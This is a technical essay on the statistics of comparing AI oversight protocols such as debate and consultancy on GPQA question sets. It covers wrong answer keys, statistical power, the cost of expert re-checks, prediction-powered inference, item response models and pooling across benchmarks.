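Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, derive the same factor for comparing two classifiers. A wrong key changes who wins a discordant question but not how many there are, so the noise is almost unaffected and still shrinks with the square root of *n*. The signal, counted in standard errors, therefore grows in proportion to

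(1 − 2*e*) × √*n*

If 10% of Main's answer keys are wrong, its 448 questions give 0.80 × 21.2 = 16.9. If 3% of Diamond's are wrong, its 198 questions give 0.94 × 14.1 = 13.2. Main's result is higher even though its error rate is over three times Diamond's. With a 10% error rate, a set would need about 273 questions to match Diamond's result.

If the true difference is 5 points and 30% of questions are discordant, power is low on both sets, at about 34% on Main and 23% on Diamond.

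The two error rates are assumptions, and the 3% for Diamond is optimistic, since Epoch AI estimates 8%. Main would lose its advantage only if about 19% of its keys were wrong. GPQA Extended is riskier. Experts could agree on an answer to about 74% of its questions, and if the other 26% all had flipped keys, its 546 questions would give only 11.2.

With four options, a wrong key often marks both systems wrong instead of reversing which one is marked correct. If the wrong key is a random incorrect option, the difference between the systems is multiplied by 1 − 4*e*/3, and the break-even falls to about 243 questions.

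Adding questions does not remove the bias that wrong answer keys introduce into absolute scores. A judge who is right on 65% of two-option questions will score 62% on average if 10% of the keys are flipped. An experimenter who knows the fraction of flipped keys, *e*, can correct for this with (score − *e*) ÷ (1 − 2*e*), but the correction also widens the margin of error.

### Errors that favour one protocol, and questions that are too easy

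The calculation fails if wrong keys hurt one protocol more than the other. Take the earlier example in which the judge is right only under debate on 17.5% of questions and only under consultancy on 12.5%. Suppose the key is wrong on 20% of the first group and 5% of the second. The measured difference is then

0.60 × 17.5 − 0.90 × 12.5 = −0.75 points

Consultancy now appears slightly better, and adding questions of the same kind only makes the wrong conclusion look more certain. This could happen if debate helped judges recognize a misconception that the question's writer shared, because their correct answers wouldn't match the key. Dorner and Hardt's result assumes that keys are at least as reliable on questions that only the better system gets right as on questions that only the worse one gets right. That is plausible if the better system fails mainly on the hardest questions, but an experimenter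 can't take it for granted.

A cheap safeguard against wrong answer keys is to have experts re-check only the discordant questions, without telling them which protocol was marked correct. If each question has two options, both protocols gave the same answer on every other question, so a wrong key there changes both scores equally and can't affect the difference. If 30% of Main's questions were discordant, this would take 134 expert answers, or about $7,800 at $58 each, compared with about $26,000 for all 448.

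Questions that non-experts can answer are a separate problem, because a question the judge gets right under every protocol adds nothing to the comparison. Main therefore beats Diamond only if at least 273 of its 448 questions are hard enough for the choice of protocol to matter. If all of Diamond's questions are that hard, at least 75 of the other 250 in Main must be too. Easy questions also reduce the measured difference in percentage points, so results from Main and Diamond are not directly comparable even when neither answer key has errors.

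### More validators or more questions

The same reasoning applies to building a set. Dorner and Hardt consider how to allocate a fixed number of labels when comparing two classifiers on two-option questions. They prove that, for large enough budgets, collecting one label on each of many questions is better than taking a majority vote on fewer. Their numerical search of more than four billion smaller cases found no exception.

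Three expert labels give more signal when they go to three different questions than when they all go to one. If each label is correct with probability *q*, taking a majority vote of three labels per question multiplies the signal by 1 + 2*q*(1 − *q*), which is at most 1.5. Using the same labels on three times as many questions, with one label each, multiplies it by √3, or about 1.73.

This result assumes that new questions are free, but expert questions are expensive. Dorner and Hardt list costly questions as an exception, along with absolute scores and errors that favour one system. Suppose a question's writer and two expert validators are each right 90% of the time, independently. The answer key has a 10% error rate if it uses the writer's answer alone, and 2.8% if it uses the majority answer of the three. The table uses the simplified schedule from the first section, with $50 for writing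 a question, $25 for each expert attempt and $33 for each non-expert attempt. The last column shows how many perfectly keyed questions would be equally informative, calculated as the number of questions times (1 − 2*e*)², where *e* is the key's error rate.

| What $100,000 pays for | Questions | Equivalent perfect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Writing only | 2,000 | 1,280 |
| Writing and two expert checks | 1,000 | 891 |
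| Writing and three non-expert attempts | 667 | 427 |
| Writing, two expert checks and three non-expert attempts | 500 | 446 |

Expert checks are a poor use of money when a question costs $50 and barely worth the money when it costs $150. Under these assumptions, they are worthwhile if they add less than 39% to the cost of a question. Paying human judges to answer each question raises that cost, which makes the checks more worthwhile. They are less worthwhile when experts share misconceptions, because a majority vote can't correct a mistake that most experts make.

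Unlike GPQA's makers, a team could also save money by asking non-experts only about questions that pass the expert check, and asking a third non-expert only when the first two disagree. If 42% of questions pass the expert check and non-experts are right 34% of the time, the average cost per question written falls from $200 to about $134. The drawback is that the team would have no non-expert score for the unfiltered set. Dorner and Hardt also suggest that collecting a third label only after a tie could make repeated labels more competitive.

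Someone who already has GPQA has different options, which the next table compares. It assumes two-option questions, 30% of them discordant, and a re-check that removes three-quarters of the errors. It also assumes a higher error rate for Main than before.

| Option | Extra expert cost | Questions | Wrong keys that matter | Minimum detectable difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond as it is | None | 198 | 8% | 13.0 |
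| Diamond with 19 new questions | $11,500 | 217 | 8% | 12.4 |
| Diamond with every key re-checked | $11,500 | 198 | 2% | 11.4 |
| Main as it is | None | 448 | 15% | 10.4 |
| Main with discordant questions re-checked | $7,800 | 448 | about 4% | 7.8 |

Re-checking is better than writing new questions here because a check costs about a tenth as much as a new question of Diamond's quality. The last option is much the best, at least with model judges, because running 250 extra questions costs little.

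A team that doesn't know its error rate can have experts re-check a random sample, but a small sample gives only a rough estimate. If they find five wrong answer keys among 50, the Wilson interval runs from 4% to 21%, which includes the 19% at which Main loses its advantage.

### Scoring probabilities and balancing subjects

Miller recommends scoring a model judge by the probability it gives the correct answer as its next token. If that probability is 70%, the question scores 0.7 instead of 1 or 0. This removes the noise from sampling the judge's answers, without repeated runs. In Miller's example with evenly spread probabilities, a single pass achieves the two-thirds cut in variance that repeated runs can only approach. The method works only when the model answers immediately. If it reasons first, the probability of the final token depends on the reasoning it happened to produce.

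Human judges have no token probabilities. They can state how confident they are, but a stated probability mixes accuracy with confidence. Suppose judges are right 60% of the time under two protocols, but say they are 70% sure under the first and 90% sure under the second. The average probability they give the correct answer rises from 54% to 58%, although they are no more accurate. The Brier score, which is the average squared distance between the stated probability and the outcome, gets worse because the added confidence isn't matched by accuracy. It rises from 0.25 to 0.33, and lower is better. Experimenters who use stated probabilities should report both the Brier score and plain accuracy.

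Stratifying by subject removes the noise from chance variation in the mix of subjects. The experimenter fixes each subject's share in advance, measures accuracy within each subject and combines the results. A sample of 50 Diamond questions would have about 22 in physics, 23 in chemistry and 5 in biology. The gain is usually small. Even for a model that scores 90% in physics and 65% in the other two subjects, the 95% margin of error on the full 198 questions falls only from 6.0 to 5.7 points.

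Difficulty is a more useful basis for grouping. For samples of 40 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, Qiu found that adjusting for difficulty reduced the standard deviation from 7.1 points for plain random samples to about 5.5. The 40 adjusted tasks were about as informative as 67 random ones. But the adjustment requires knowing how many easy and hard tasks the target contains. That is possible for a fixed set of 500 tasks that other systems have already attempted, but not for all the questions that experts might have written.

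### Comparative signals from other models

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLMs When They Do Not Know the Answer*, try to extract more information from each question by asking the tested model to compare other models' solutions. A model that can't solve a problem may still recognise the better of two attempts. On Diamond, their method has four steps:

1. The tested model answers the question once and gets a 1 or a 0.
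2. Auxiliary models write 11 pairs of solutions, and the tested model chooses the better one in each pair.
3. For each pair, Gemini 3 Flash reads the question, the two solutions and the choice, then predicts the probability that the tested model answers correctly.
4. The question's final score is the original 1 or 0, minus the prediction from the first pair, plus the average prediction from the other ten.

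The two predictions have the same expected value, so the correction adds no bias even if Gemini predicts badly. The correction reduces noise if the first prediction tends to be higher when the tested model answers correctly.

Dong and colleagues tested ten models on 50 Diamond questions and compared the results with each model's score on all 198. The ordinary score was off by 5.2 points on average. The corrected score was off by 2.3 points when GPT-5 mini wrote both solutions, and by 2.2 when DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote one of them. The correction brought all ten estimates closer to the full score with either set of solutions. The largest error, for a model with a full score of 47.0%, fell from 15.0 points to 9.4 with one set of solutions and 9.8 with the other.

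They also compared the method with repeated runs for five of the models, allowing 12 calls to the tested model per question. Twelve ordinary answers gave an average error of 2.9 points, while one answer and 11 comparisons gave 2.0 and 1.8. The method did better for four of the five models. The 12 calls don't include writing the auxiliary solutions or producing Gemini's predictions.

These gains are hard to reconcile with the method's own theory. Under its variance formula, the method does not reduce question sampling noise, yet the choice of 50 questions probably caused most of the error. The theory also predicts a gain only if the comparison carries information about whether this particular answer is correct. In the comparison prompt that Dong and colleagues publish, the model sees the two solutions but not its own answer. If it answers and compares in separate calls, the random variation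 in the two is independent, and the formula predicts no gain. Repeating the test on many random subsets of Diamond would show whether the improvement is real. Their checks with different subsets used AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems.

If an experimenter already uses all 198 questions, the method could at best remove the noise from sampling the model's answers. It also can't correct for differences in set-up. Dong and colleagues list four Diamond scores for one DeepSeek model, ranging from 40.2% to 65.2%, and attribute such gaps to randomness and small question sets. Chance alone is unlikely to produce a 25-point gap on the same questions, so the testers probably ran the model differently.

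### Combining expert labels with model labels

Prediction-powered inference is a way to combine a few expert labels with many cheap ones from a model. Suppose experts check a system's answers to *n* questions, and a model checks the same answers plus the answers to *N* further questions. The estimate of the system's accuracy is

average model label on the *N* questions + average of (expert label − model label) on the *n* questions

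The second term measures the model's bias and removes it. A refined version gives the model's labels less weight when they are less informative, so that with the best weight they never increase the variance. With unlimited model labels, the refined version multiplies the value of each expert label by at most

1 ÷ (1 − *ρ*²)

where *ρ* is the correlation between the expert's and the model's labels.

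For example, suppose a system is right 80% of the time and a model accepts 90% of its correct answers and rejects 65% of its wrong ones. The model agrees with the experts 85% of the time, but its verdicts have a correlation of only 0.54 with theirs. Adding the model's verdicts to 100 expert labels therefore gives at most the precision of 141 expert labels alone. At $58 a label, that saves at most about $2,400.

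Model predictions that often agree with human labels can add even less information. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, a 2026 paper on chatbot comparisons, GPT-5.2 agreed with people's preferences 68% of the time, but the correlation was 0.18. At that correlation, 1,000 human labels combined with the model's predictions give about as much precision as 1,034 human labels alone.

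Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that if the judging model agrees with the true labels no more often than the tested system is right, no unbiased method of this kind can more than double the effective number of expert labels. In their experiments with MMLU and a chatbot test, the gain stayed below twofold except when leading models judged a much weaker one. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels helped, but the gain still stayed below twofold when the tested model was stronger than the judge. The limit rises if the judge makes fewer mistakes than the tested system, for instance because checking an answer is easier than finding it, but scalable oversight is mainly concerned with cases where the judge makes more.

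The method requires correct expert labels, and the *n* questions must be a random sample from the same population as the *N*. Diamond fails the second condition if the other questions come from an unfiltered pool, because a model's bias on the filtered questions may differ from its bias elsewhere. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most versions also assume that earlier results did not influence which questions received expert labels, although newer versions relax this. Finally, the extra questions have to be cheap, because if an expert must write each one, the method saves only the cost of labelling them.

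### Predicting a full score from 100 questions

Item response models, which come from educational testing, describe how people with different abilities answer questions of different difficulty. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, applied them to language models to make large benchmarks cheaper to run. They model the probability that model *l* answers question *i* correctly as

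*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(*βᵢ* − *αᵢ* · *θₗ*))

Here *θₗ* describes the model's abilities, *αᵢ* describes which abilities the question requires, and *βᵢ* is higher for harder questions.

They first estimate *α* and *β* from the answers of models that have already taken the whole benchmark. They then group similar questions and choose one from each group, for about 100 in all. A new model answers only those questions. Its answers give an estimate of its abilities, which the formula uses to predict its results on the rest. On MMLU, which has about 14,000 questions, the best version's estimates differed from recent models' full scores by 1.9 points on average. For a model with 70% accuracy, a random sample of 100 questions would typically miss by about 3.7 points.

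The method can fail if a new model has an unusual pattern of strengths or if the formula fits the answers poorly. Later work suggests that simple random samples are hard to beat on average, but that any individual sample is unreliable. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) studies this unreliability, and *HoloCosm* (2026) points out that it matters because evaluators usually fix one subset and reuse it for every model.

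These methods reproduce the full-set score, including any error in it. Suppose *tinyBenchmarks* could predict a Diamond score from 100 questions with an average error of 2 points. At 80% accuracy, the full 198 questions have a 95% margin of error of 5.6 points as an estimate of wider ability, and the prediction error would raise this to about 7.4. A random sample of 100 questions has a margin of 7.8, so the method would reduce the margin very little. It could save human judges' time if the aim were only to estimate the Diamond score, but the question parameters would have to come from people working under the same protocol, and few experiments have enough such people.

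### Pooling across question sets

An experimenter could also combine Diamond with other expert sets. Bowyer and colleagues reject pooling all the answers into one large sample, because questions from different tasks are not draws from the same population. A hierarchical model instead gives each set its own true result and assumes that these results vary around a common average. Bowyer and colleagues use such a model for groups of related questions, with an overall accuracy, a separate accuracy for each group, and a parameter for how much the groups differ. The same structure works for whole question sets.

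For a difference between two protocols, the variance of the pooled average over *k* equally precise sets is

(*s*² + *τ*²) ÷ *k*

where *s* is the standard error of the difference in one set and *τ* is the spread of the true differences between sets. Three sets the size of Diamond, each with 30% discordant questions, have an *s* of about 3.9 points. If the true difference is the same in all three, the margin falls from 7.6 points for one set to 4.4 for the average. If *τ* is 5 points, the margin is 7.2, hardly better than for a single set. The real uncertainty is larger still, because three results are far too few to estimate *τ* well.

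A hierarchical model also pulls each set's estimate towards the average, most strongly when the set is small. Suppose an AI model scores 57.9% on Diamond's 19 biology questions, and accuracy typically varies across subjects around a mean of 80%, with a standard deviation of 10 points. The biology estimate moves to about 70%, and its margin of error narrows from 22 points to 15. This improves the estimate if biology is an ordinary subject that happened to produce a low score, but if models really are much weaker in biology, the adjustment understates that weakness.

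Pooling question sets assumes that, before seeing the results, the experimenter has no reason to expect one set to differ from the others in a particular direction. This assumption is doubtful for a mixture of expert science questions and school mathematics, such as the five tasks Kenton and colleagues combined. Their pooled result depends mostly on tasks that don't test specialist knowledge.

Scores from other benchmarks are a weaker substitute for pooling results by question. *Submodular Benchmark Selection* (2026) predicts a model's missing scores from its scores on other benchmarks, using correlations among earlier models' scores. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) tests another predictor, whose median error was below 15% of the score on 35 of 49 benchmarks. For a score of 80%, an error of 15% is 12 points, about twice the margin of error from running Diamond.

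Jiang and colleagues compared disagreement resolution with debate and got opposite results on GPQA and SuperGPQA. Assuming the true difference is the same on both sets, the pooled advantage of disagreement resolution is −0.4 points, with a cautious interval from about −8 to +7. But the difference probably depends on the share of questions that the stronger model got right, which the pooled average ignores. A hierarchical model that included this share as a predictor would be more informative, although it would need more than two question sets to estimate the relationship.
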